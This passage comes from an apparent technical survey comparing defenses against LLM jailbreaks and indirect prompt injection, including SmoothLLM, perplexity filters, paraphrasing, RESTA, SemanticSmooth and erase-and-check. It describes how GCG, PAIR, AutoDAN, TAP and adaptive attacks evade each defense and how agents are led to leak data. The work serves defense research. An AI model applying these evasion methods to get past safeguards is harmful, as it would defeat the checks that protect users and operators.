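The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. For such a prompt, the corrected formula gives these values with ten copies:

| k | α at q = 5% | DSP at q = 5% | α at q = 10% | DSP at q = 10% |
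|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

At q = 5% the system swaps only eight characters, so a suffix with k = 8 fails only if all eight swaps land in it and each puts in a different character. These settings almost always stop a suffix with k = 2 but almost never stop one with k = 8.

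SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore depends on k, a property of the attack that an operator has no way to know when an unfamiliar prompt arrives. If an attacker finds a suffix that still works after more alteration, the guarantee remains true but no longer applies. The image guarantee avoids this problem because it depends on the size of the attacker's change and a margin that the operator can measure.

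The calculation also assumes that altering the request has no effect. SmoothLLM does alter the request, which could make the model less likely to refuse if a change breaks up a word that triggers refusal.

### A probabilistic version

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether suffixes really stop working after a fixed number of changes. On Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, the ASR fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. With swaps, their fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2 was

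ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

According to this curve, attacks still succeed about 15% of the time after two changed characters, 6% after five and 3% after eight. The rate never falls below 1.3%.

They therefore replace k-unstable with (k, ε)-unstable, which allows an altered suffix to work with a probability of at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. The new lower bound is

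α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k characters of the suffix change)

Setting ε to zero recovers the original assumption. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator accepts an ε of 0.05, and the curve gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q at 10%, α is at least about 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a DSP of 95%, though two would be enough by their formula.

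The weak point is that ε is defined for a single suffix, but its value comes from a curve that averages over many. Suppose 5 suffixes in 100 survive every alteration and the other 95 never do. The measured ε would be 0.05 and the formula would give a DSP above 99%. But 5% of the attacks would still succeed, however many copies the system used, because voting only helps when a suffix survives some alterations and not others.

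The new guarantee also depends on which attacks the operator has measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say their fitted values may not hold for other attacks or models, and assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. The probabilistic version describes known suffixes more accurately, but it offers no more protection than the original against unknown ones.

### Results against GCG

Robey and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests against Vicuna-13B and about 51% against Llama-2-7B. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%.

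Even two copies helped considerably. The table gives the ASR in percent with q at 10%.

| Model | No defense | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

With two copies, an attack succeeds only if the judge labels both responses as jailbreaks, so the two-copy result can be used to estimate how often a single altered copy would succeed. If every suffix on Vicuna were equally likely to survive the swaps, the single-copy rate would be √0.139, or 37%. If some suffixes always survived and the rest never did, it would be 14%. The average α is therefore between 0.63 and 0.86, which is high enough for a vote to help.

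This is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, that changing 10% of a suffix's characters was enough to bring the ASR below 1%. According to the appendix, that measurement came from running SmoothLLM with between two and ten copies, so the low figure may already include the effect of voting.

SmoothLLM also brought the ASR below 1% on five commercial models, using GCG suffixes transferred from Vicuna and Llama 2. Only GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 had been very vulnerable without the defense. The Vicuna suffixes had succeeded on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 24.9% of those to PaLM-2, but on less than 6% of those to GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. For each model, the reported result is the best of 30 combinations of N and q, chosen after seeing the attack results. An operator would have to choose the settings beforehand and might get slightly worse results.

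Other groups have found somewhat higher attack success rates. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, tested ten copies with 10% swaps on Vicuna-13B, and GCG's success rate fell from 94% to 7%. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, measured 0% with swaps, 8% with patches and 14% with insertions on the same model. SmoothLLM clearly stops most static GCG suffixes, but it doesn't reliably keep their success rate below 1%.

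### Results against readable prompts

A few typos rarely destroy the meaning of a readable PAIR prompt. Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM, using ten copies and q = 5%, with two other defenses on the JailbreakBench behaviors. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG | Removing non-dictionary words | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
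| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Removing non-dictionary words | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 and nearly halved it on Vicuna. The paper's text reports a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5, but its table shows a drop from 76% to 12%, which is about sixfold. The perplexity filter did almost as well on that model. Hase and colleagues found a smaller drop on Vicuna-13B, from 84% to 66%.

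Against GCG, a perplexity filter matched SmoothLLM with far less computation. Hase and colleagues also found a threshold that caught every GCG prompt in their set and rejected less than 1% of harmless ones. A service that only needs to stop plain GCG suffixes would have little reason to run ten copies of each prompt. SmoothLLM is more useful against attacks that a filter misses, though it handles those less well than it handles GCG.

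### What the copies cost

SmoothLLM needs N model responses for every prompt. The model can generate them in parallel, so the delay grows much less than the computation. On one GPU, Vicuna took 3.66 seconds per prompt with two swapped copies and 4.21 seconds with ten. But a busy service has no spare capacity, so it would need roughly N times the hardware for generating responses.

Robey and colleagues argue that most of the burden falls on the attacker, because GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. They estimate the difference at five to six orders of magnitude. But if the defense uses ten copies, the attacker makes 25,600 times as many queries, which is closer to four orders of magnitude. The comparison also understates the defense's burden, since an attacker can search once and reuse the suffix, while the operator runs the extra copies on every prompt, including harmless ones.

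The typos also make the answers worse. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two-choice questions. The table gives accuracy in percent at q = 5%.

| Setting | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| Patches, N = 20 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| Patches, N = 10 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| Swaps, N = 20 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| Swaps, N = 10 | 62.1 | 66.1 |

The paper's main text cites the patch results with 20 copies, the best at this level of alteration. Swaps with ten copies or fewer gave the strongest results against GCG. Guessing would score 50%, so Llama 2 with ten swapped copies lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

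On OpenBookQA, ten swapped copies lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 23.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, although Robey and colleagues describe the losses on this benchmark and ToxiGen as particularly small. The ToxiGen scores barely changed, but both models had started within three points of the 50% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

The damage is larger on open-ended instructions. In tests by Hase and colleagues, SmoothLLM lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval win rate from 61.5% to 27.8%, and its accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 47% to 24%. Ji and colleagues measured a fall from 86.9% to 58.7% on a 200-prompt sample of AlpacaEval. The two AlpacaEval drops are relative losses of 55% and 32%, while Jain and colleagues found losses of 8% to 15% for paraphrasing and retokenization.

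### Answering the original prompt

A system can avoid most of this loss by using the altered copies only to decide whether to answer, and then answering the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried this and raised the voting threshold so that the vote is 1 only if the judge labels all N responses as jailbreaks. The ASR stayed about the same, at no more than 2% for GCG on four models and 43% for PAIR on Vicuna, and performance on IFEval matched that of the undefended model.

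The paper says that the system answers the original prompt when the vote is 0. That can't be right for an attack, because the model refuses most altered copies of a GCG prompt. The vote would be 0, and the system would then send the model the intact suffix. The reported results fit the opposite rule, in which the system answers the original prompt only if the model refused none of the copies. Lin and colleagues clearly state a similar rule for their defense. If the model complies with most copies, the defense answers the original question, and otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

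Under this rule, a harmless user gets either an ordinary answer or an unnecessary refusal, so the side effect is false refusals instead of worse answers. Requiring all N copies to comply could produce many false refusals, since one badly garbled copy might be enough to cause one.

### Confused replies that count as jailbreaks

More alteration doesn't always lower the measured ASR. With four copies or fewer, Robey and colleagues sometimes found a higher ASR at q = 20% than at lower settings. At 20%, the altered prompt was often unreadable, and the model replied that the question didn't make sense. This harmless reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases, so the judge labelled it a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues call the level of alteration at which this starts to happen the incoherency threshold.

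Some of the reported attack successes are therefore false, and the true ASR at high q is lower than reported. But the same mistake can also make the defense fail, because the judge is part of it. Suppose that ten copies produce six confused replies, three refusals and one harmful answer. The judge labels seven of them as jailbreaks, so the vote is 1, and the system returns one of those seven at random. The user has a one-in-seven chance of getting the harmful answer, although only one copy in ten produced it. If the judge had labeled the confused replies as harmless, the vote would have been 0 and the system would not have returned the harmful answer.

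### The adaptive test

GCG needs gradients, and it cannot get them through SmoothLLM because random character swaps and a majority vote do not vary smoothly with the prompt. Robey and colleagues conclude that GCG cannot attack the defended system adaptively, but their argument rules out only a direct attack. Researchers who study image classifiers commonly get around such obstacles by attacking a differentiable approximation, called a surrogate, and Robey and colleagues did the same.

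Their first idea was to average GCG's loss over the altered copies. Changing characters also changes the number of tokens, however, so the copies' gradients had different sizes and they couldn't combine them. They therefore altered tokens instead of characters, which keeps the length fixed, and minimized

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(agreeable opening | request + altered suffix j)

where j runs over the N altered versions of the suffix. A suffix with a low loss works on average even after random token changes. When they tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM with ten copies, the ASR was no higher than for suffixes optimized against the undefended model.

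This is better than testing only static suffixes, but it's still a fairly weak test. The surrogate alters only the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM also alters the request. The surrogate also replaces whole tokens, whereas SmoothLLM changes characters, which can break one token into several, so a suffix that withstands the surrogate's changes may not withstand SmoothLLM's. Finally, the search is harder than ordinary GCG because one suffix has to work in many altered versions, so it may have missed sturdy suffixes that exist. The result shows that one straightforward adaptation of GCG doesn't work.

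An attacker can also avoid the problem with a method that needs no gradients of the whole system. Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and Liu's AutoDAN directly against defended models. SmoothLLM with swaps reduced the success rate of adaptive PAIR from 76% to 48% on Vicuna and from 52% to 36% on GPT-3.5, and that of adaptive AutoDAN from 90% to 56% on Vicuna. DJA, which lost almost none of its success under SmoothLLM, also searches without these gradients.

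### Rewording the copies

If typos damage harmless prompts too much and disrupt readable attacks too little, the system can reword the copies instead. Ji and colleagues call this SemanticSmooth and use seven transformations: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and converting to a structured format. The protected model rewords the copies, and GPT-3.5 judges the responses.

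Different transformations suit different prompts. Correcting the spelling removes much of a GCG suffix and barely affects a well-written question. It also does little to a PAIR prompt, but summarizing that prompt may remove the fictional story it relies on. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the transformations for each prompt, rewarding the network when the language model refused an attack or correctly answered a harmless instruction.

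The table compares the defenses on Vicuna-13B. The first three columns give the ASR of static attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, and all figures are percentages.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| Single paraphrase | 20 | 36 | 50 | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| SemanticSmooth, random choice | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
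| SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |

Choosing transformations at random had no clear advantage over a single paraphrase. It stopped more GCG attacks but fewer PAIR attacks, and scored lower on AlpacaEval. Most of SemanticSmooth's improvement came from using a trained network to choose the transformations, which lowered scores by only about 3 points on each benchmark of harmless prompts. The network learned to choose summarizing or reformatting for attacks and minor changes for harmless prompts, so it works partly as an attack detector.

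Its training prompts came from GCG, PAIR and IFEval, which gives it an advantage in three of the five columns. But it also did well on AutoDAN and AlpacaEval, which weren't in the training data. Adaptive attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 34% of the time with PAIR and 42% with AutoDAN. Ji and colleagues didn't test an adaptive GCG.

Their rewordings also suggest that GCG suffixes aren't always meaningless to the model. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it turned the suffix into an intelligible instruction in 83 cases, such as a request for a certain output format, programming language or tone. In the other 17, it dropped the suffix or left no recognizable strategy. To test whether the paraphrases captured what the suffixes meant to the model, the researchers showed people one of the model's responses and two paraphrased prompts, made from different suffixes for the same request. People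 picked the prompt behind the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes therefore seem to work partly through a crude meaning, which could help them survive rewording.

### Adding noise inside the model

Hase and colleagues return to continuous noise with their defense, RESTA. It adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input tokens, instead of changing the text. It adds noise only to the user's part of the input, since an attacker can't write the system prompt.

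RESTA makes ten noisy versions of the input. The model predicts the next token from each version, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to the reply and to all ten versions. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the original input without noise or voting. Like GCG, RESTA relies on replies usually continuing the way they start.

RESTA needs no judge, so it avoids the problem of confused replies. It also generates much less text. For a 500-token answer, ten full SmoothLLM responses come to 5,000 tokens, while RESTA generates 10 × 20 + 480, or 680. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial model doesn't have.

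The noise can point in any direction or follow the direction of each embedding. Noise that follows the embedding's direction mainly changes its length. Hase and colleagues suspected that an embedding's direction carries much of its meaning. The table gives results in percent for Vicuna-13B with noise along the embedding's direction, where σ is the strength of the noise.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
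|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | not given | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

At σ = 1.0, RESTA did better than SmoothLLM in every column. To find out why, the researchers combined RESTA's token-by-token vote with random character changes. At the setting they chose for comparison, GCG succeeded 44% of the time and the AlpacaEval win rate was 47.5%. The embedding noise therefore seems to account for much of RESTA's advantage.

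RESTA still lost a third or more of the IFEval score at these settings, possibly because the noise obscures details such as a required word count. All the attacks were static prompts from a public collection. An adaptive test would be especially important for RESTA because its noise is continuous and an attacker who knows the model could optimize against it without switching from characters to tokens.

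### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the suffix being fragile. The version for suffixes works like this:

1. The operator chooses a maximum suffix length of d tokens.
2. The system erases the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d.
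3. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each shortened version.
4. If the filter flags any of them as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request by itself, the system also rejects the attacked prompt. A filter that flags 95% of plain harmful requests therefore guarantees that the system rejects at least 95% of the same requests with any suffix of up to d tokens. This holds even if the suffix is readable and the attacker knows the defense.

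SmoothLLM's guarantee needs a value for k, which depends on an attack the operator hasn't seen. The guarantee for erase-and-check needs only the filter's detection rate on plain requests, which the operator can measure, and a limit on the suffix's length. An attacker can exceed that limit, but the operator can raise it by running more checks.

The main practical problem with erase-and-check is the number of checks it needs. Covering a 20-token suffix takes 21 checks. If the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, covering three of them in a 40-token prompt would take 10,701. Each check can also wrongly reject a harmless prompt. If each had an independent false positive rate of 0.5%, 21 checks would reject 10% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because shortened versions of the same prompt resemble each other, but Ji and colleagues attribute the defense's poor scores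 on harmless tasks to false positives. In their comparison, erase-and-check lowered Vicuna's score by 24 points on each harmless benchmark.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that reword the request or surround it with a long story, because erasing a few tokens from the end doesn't recover the original request. Static AutoDAN succeeded 2% of the time against erase-and-check on Vicuna, presumably because the filter classified most of its prompts as harmful anyway, but when Ji and colleagues ran AutoDAN directly against the defended model, it succeeded 60% of the time.

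## The defenses compared and tested by attackers who know them

Results from separate studies can't be used to rank the defenses, because the studies used different models, judges and thresholds. Testing every defense on the same attack prompts is fairer. When Robey and colleagues did this with the JailbreakBench behaviors, a perplexity filter matched SmoothLLM against GCG but was much less effective against PAIR's readable prompts on Vicuna.

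### The same prompts for every defense

Lin and colleagues found a similar difference in 2026. The filter reduced the ASR of static GCG to zero on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the strongest result against GCG in their comparison, but it did little against PAIR. They also ran PAIR directly against each defended model. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Defense and attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
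|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, static PAIR | 96 | 12 | 32 | 42 |
| Perplexity filter, adaptive PAIR | 98 | 12 | 32 | 46 |
| SmoothLLM, adaptive PAIR | 60 | 8 | 28 | 40 |

Adapting to the filter barely helped PAIR, presumably because its prompts were already readable enough to pass. SmoothLLM did clearly better than the filter only on Vicuna. All of these rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 requests per model. SmoothLLM's lead of 4 to 6 points on the other models would then amount to two or three requests. The zeros against GCG come from attacks that were not adapted to the defense, and GCG recovered most of its success against a lenient filter once Boreiko and colleagues adapted it.

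In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, SALO, with other defenses on newer models. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each defense stopped. For the undefended model, this is 100 minus the ASR.

| Model | Prompts | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | SALO |
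|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain requests | 97.9 | 0 | 94.4 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 71.2 | 100 | 94.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Liu's AutoDAN | 55.6 | 32.8 | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Plain requests | 65.0 | 1.5 | 58.1 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 44.6 | 100 | 55.8 | 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Liu's AutoDAN | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain requests | 96.9 | 0 | 81.7 | 98.3 |
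| Llama-3.1-8B | GCG | 88.3 | 100 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Liu's AutoDAN | 54.4 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 100 |

The perplexity filter flagged every GCG prompt on all three models and, as intended, almost no plain requests, so it was detecting the suffix.

Hu, Wang and colleagues consider the 10% false positive rate conservative because XSTest's harmless questions resemble harmful ones, so everyday prompts should cause fewer false alarms. That makes sense for a detector that judges what a prompt asks for, but perplexity doesn't depend on how dangerous a question seems, and XSTest's questions are ordinary English. A service whose users paste in code and web addresses could easily see more false alarms at the same threshold.

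SmoothLLM removed nearly all of the GCG suffix's effect on Llama-3.1, but it also made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests that had no suffix. Without a defense, the suffix raised the ASR from 3.1% to 11.7%. Under SmoothLLM, it raised the ASR only from 18.3% to 19.4%. As a result, the model resisted 80.6% of the GCG prompts with SmoothLLM and 88.3% without it. The other two models showed the same pattern in a milder form. The suffix's effect fell from 27 points to zero on Qwen and from 20 to 2 on Mistral, while refusals of plain requests also fell.

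Random typos can break up the words that trigger a refusal, which fits what Li and colleagues found when they altered single characters. The calibration may also have contributed, because SmoothLLM was held to 10% false alarms instead of using its usual majority vote, and a stricter threshold would miss more harmful prompts.

*SelfGrader* (2026) reports much weaker results for perplexity filtering. On Llama-3-8B, 62% of GCG prompts passed the filter, and the ASR fell only from 13% to 10%. A more lenient threshold could explain the whole difference, which is a good reason to distrust any detection rate reported without a false positive rate. The filter took 0.2 seconds per prompt but added about 21 gigabytes of memory, presumably for the scoring model.

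SALO reads the model's internal activations instead of the text. A model processes a prompt from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations at the earlier tokens, where the request is. Hu, Wang and colleagues trained a small network to recognize the pattern that harmful requests normally leave in those activations. The network also reads the activations at the suffix's tokens, which may be why GCG still lowered its detection rate on Llama-3.1 from 98% to 85%.

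Their adaptive test has the same weakness as the early tests of perplexity filters. They ran GCG against both the model and the detector on 70 requests. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but the share of prompts that produced harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%. Only one prompt in 70 both evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer. The search ran for a tenth as many steps as in the 2023 tests and prioritized evading the detector over making the model comply. A longer search with a different balance between these goals might have done better.

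### Instructions hidden in an email

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model will read while working for a user. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* studied attacks meant to make Gemini send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. An attack counts as successful only if the model makes the right function call with the right data, so a program can check the result without a judge.

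The study used three main attacks. Beam Search finds strings of unreadable tokens, while Actor-Critic and TAP use language models to write readable text.

With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the perplexity filter caught 75% of the Beam Search injections on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. As its designers would expect, it caught none of the readable injections. The percentages equal 12 and 11 out of 16, so they probably come from very few injections.

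Paraphrasing did better. The system reworded only the retrieved text, and the success rate of the best Beam Search injection fell from 84% to zero on Flash and from 99% to 0.8% on Pro. Actor-Critic's success rate fell to 1% or less, although its injections are readable. TAP still succeeded 40% of the time on Flash and 36% on Pro. The average quality score of email summaries rose slightly. Paraphrasing did less harm here than on AlpacaEval, perhaps because an agent's paraphraser can leave the user's own instructions alone. But according to the study, its emails may not have been complicated enough to reveal a loss of quality.

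The results on Gemini 2.0 Flash were much worse. The table gives the ASR in percent for the task of stealing a passport number through a calendar event. Without a defense, all three attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search, static | 97.8 | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| Beam Search, adaptive | 68.0 | 4.8 | 64.8 |
| Actor-Critic, static | 65.4 | 53.0 | 18.0 |
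| Actor-Critic, adaptive | 75.0 | 31.2 | 82.4 |
| TAP, static | 99.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| TAP, adaptive | 62.4 | 95.2 | 82.2 |

On Gemini 2.0, the filter apparently did nothing against the unreadable Beam Search text that it had mostly caught on Gemini 1.5. Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. For Gemini 1.5, the study reports the share of injections the filter flagged. For Gemini 2.0, it reports the success rate of the best injection. If a filter catches 12 of 16 injections, the attacker can still use the other four, and one of those may work almost every time. The second measure is closer to what a real attacker would do, since an attacker doesn't have to send the injections that fail.

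Adapting to a defense sometimes made an attack weaker. The study suggests that a defended model can give the search such poor feedback that it misses injections that would work. An attacker can try both the original and adapted attacks, so the higher figure in each pair is the better estimate of a defense's weakness. Using the higher figures, the best attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against the filter, 95.2% against paraphrasing and 82.4% against spotlighting.

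None of these adaptive tests included retokenization, but Google's version of Spotlighting is a useful stand-in. It inserts a special token at every eighth character of the retrieved text and adds an instruction not to trust that text. The study found that it works mainly by breaking up the injection's tokens. Adapting the Actor-Critic attack to this defense raised the attack's success rate from 18% to 82%. BPE-dropout might hold up somewhat better, because it splits the text differently each time, so an attacker can't plan for one fixed pattern.

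Training the model did more against unreadable text than any of these external defenses. After Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful injections, adaptive Beam Search, which produces such text, succeeded 0% of the time in the calendar task and 4.2% in an email task. TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar task. Testing only with fixed attacks would have hidden this weakness, because in a separate set of 1,799 prompts, injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5.

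### An attacker with the agent's weights

Google's attackers could query Gemini but didn't have its weights. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the agent and the defense. It tests eight defenses, including perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, on 100 injections. Half were instructions to do something harmful, such as making a payment, and half were instructions to steal data. The two agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B.

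The table compares plain injections with injections that also contain an optimized string. The static strings were optimized using GCG with no defense in place. The adaptive strings were either readable, so that they would pass the perplexity filter, or optimized to still work after paraphrasing. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Defense | Agent | Plain injection, no defense | Static string, defended | Adaptive string, defended |
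|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 56 | 24 | 76 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 9 | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 56 | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 9 | 8 | 54 |

Paraphrasing worked almost like a perfect suffix defense against the static strings, returning the ASR on both agents to about the level of a plain injection, as it had with Vicuna and Guanaco in 2023. The adaptive strings raised the ASR above that level by 23 points on Vicuna and 45 points on Llama.

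The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any tool response with a plain injection, so it could flag only responses with added strings. It caught 65% of the GCG strings and about 1% of the adaptive ones. On Vicuna, an attacker facing the filter would have succeeded 56% of the time with a plain injection, compared with 24% with a static GCG string.

Jain and colleagues had shown that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could make it return adversarial text unchanged. Zhan and colleagues showed that such an attack could also change an agent's actions, which is a serious problem for paraphrasing. But each agent's own model did the paraphrasing, so the attacker had to attack only one model. A separate paraphraser with secret weights should be harder to attack, but they didn't test one. They also didn't measure how the defenses affected ordinary tasks. With 100 cases, each rate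 could be off by as much as 10 points.

### Twelve broken defenses, none of them these four

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known critique of the field's methods, Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers usually test a defense on a fixed set of old attack prompts or with a general-purpose optimizer given little compute. Neither test measures how well the defense holds up against someone who studies it and works to break it. Researchers on image classifiers learned this a decade ago, and Nasr and colleagues think the study of language models is in a worse state now than the study of image classifiers was then.

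"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defenses using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a public competition with more than 500 people. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority of them.

The 12 defenses don't include perplexity filtering, paraphrasing, retokenization or SmoothLLM, so the paper's 90% figure isn't evidence about those four, though people sometimes cite the paper as if it had broken every defense. Three of the 12 rely on instructions or markers in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), three on training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign), and two on a test meant to be kept secret from the attacker (Data Sentinel and MELON). The other four are separate detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).

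Of the defenses tested, the detectors are the most similar to those in this report. Three of them are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks, much like the suffix classifier that Khachaturov and Mullins built. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against every detector except PIGuard, where it succeeded 71% of the time. After every attempt, the attack received the detector's confidence score, which few real services would reveal. Without the scores, the search would presumably be slower, but human competitors also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors.

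The attacks that worked in the paper are still relevant to the four defenses. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. Their published examples of successful attacks are readable prompts that use invented policies or fictional scenarios. A perplexity filter has nothing to detect in such a prompt, and a paraphraser would tend to preserve the story. An attacker who can write persuasive prose doesn't need a gradient attack, although one did succeed 96% of the time against RPO.

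### What secrecy and cost are worth

Jain and colleagues base their case for gray-box defenses on secrecy and on the computation that attacks require. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on computational difficulty, as it does in encryption, but not that it can depend on an amount of computing power an attacker can rent.

The argument that a defense helps by raising the attacker's computing costs looks weak on the evidence since 2023. Jain and colleagues were considering GCG, which uses roughly 256,000 queries per suffix, but adaptive TAP needed only 1,080 to find the injection that beat paraphrasing 95.2% of the time on Gemini 2.0. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a highly successful injection against the undefended model cost less than $10. Making GCG more expensive does little good when the attacker has a cheaper method. The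 attacker can also spread the cost over many uses, because one injection worked across hundreds of conversations not used in the search.

Keeping a defense secret helps, but the one direct measurement suggests it doesn't help much. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. The search attack succeeded against MELON 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defense worked and 76% of the time when they didn't, so secrecy prevented about a fifth of the successes. Secrecy might help a paraphraser more, since the attacker would have to get exact text through a model they can't inspect.

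Jain and colleagues set aside white-box attackers because they could train away a model's refusals. This is a good reason for jailbreaks, but it fails for indirect prompt injection. If a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same weights and use them to optimize an attack, but can't retrain the company's copy. The setting Zhan and colleagues tested is therefore realistic for such agents, provided the attacker can also find out or guess the agent's instructions.

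SmoothLLM has not been tested against the strongest of these methods. Robey and colleagues found that a GCG suffix optimized on an approximation of SmoothLLM did no better than a static one. Nasr and colleagues hold that an experiment can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust, so by their standard this result shows only that one attempt failed. A mathematical guarantee like that of erase-and-check doesn't depend, within its length limit, on how hard anyone has tried to break the defense. *Breaking the Assumptions* notes that erase-and-check's reported certified accuracies were 92% and 99% with its two safety filters.

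The two camps disagree less about what operators should do. Nasr and colleagues write that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attackers. Seven of them also worked on the Gemini study, which recommends several layers of defense because these make attacks take more effort and push attackers toward methods that are easier to notice. The camps disagree mainly about what a researcher can claim from a low ASR on static prompts. The critics have the better case here, because in both agent studies adaptive attacks on paraphrasing succeeded far more often than static ones.

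### Using two defenses together

Sending only flagged prompts to a paraphraser, as Jain and colleagues suggest, would spare ordinary users some refusals and take less time than paraphrasing every prompt. According to the Gemini study, paraphrasing has to finish before the main model can start, whereas a filter can run alongside the model, and the system can discard the answer if the filter flags the prompt. Only flagged prompts would therefore have to wait for the paraphraser.

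For security, though, it can be a poor combination. An attack succeeds if it works and the filter misses it, or if the filter flags it but it still works after rewording. Xiu and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B allow a rough estimate. The first two columns of figures show their measured ASRs in percent. The other two are calculated from these, assuming that the defenses act on the same prompts in the same way.

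| Attack | Filter alone | Paraphrasing alone | Paraphrase only flagged prompts | Block flagged prompts, paraphrase the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | 12 | at most 12 | 0 |
| COLD-Attack | 26 | 4 | 26 to 30 | at most 4 |

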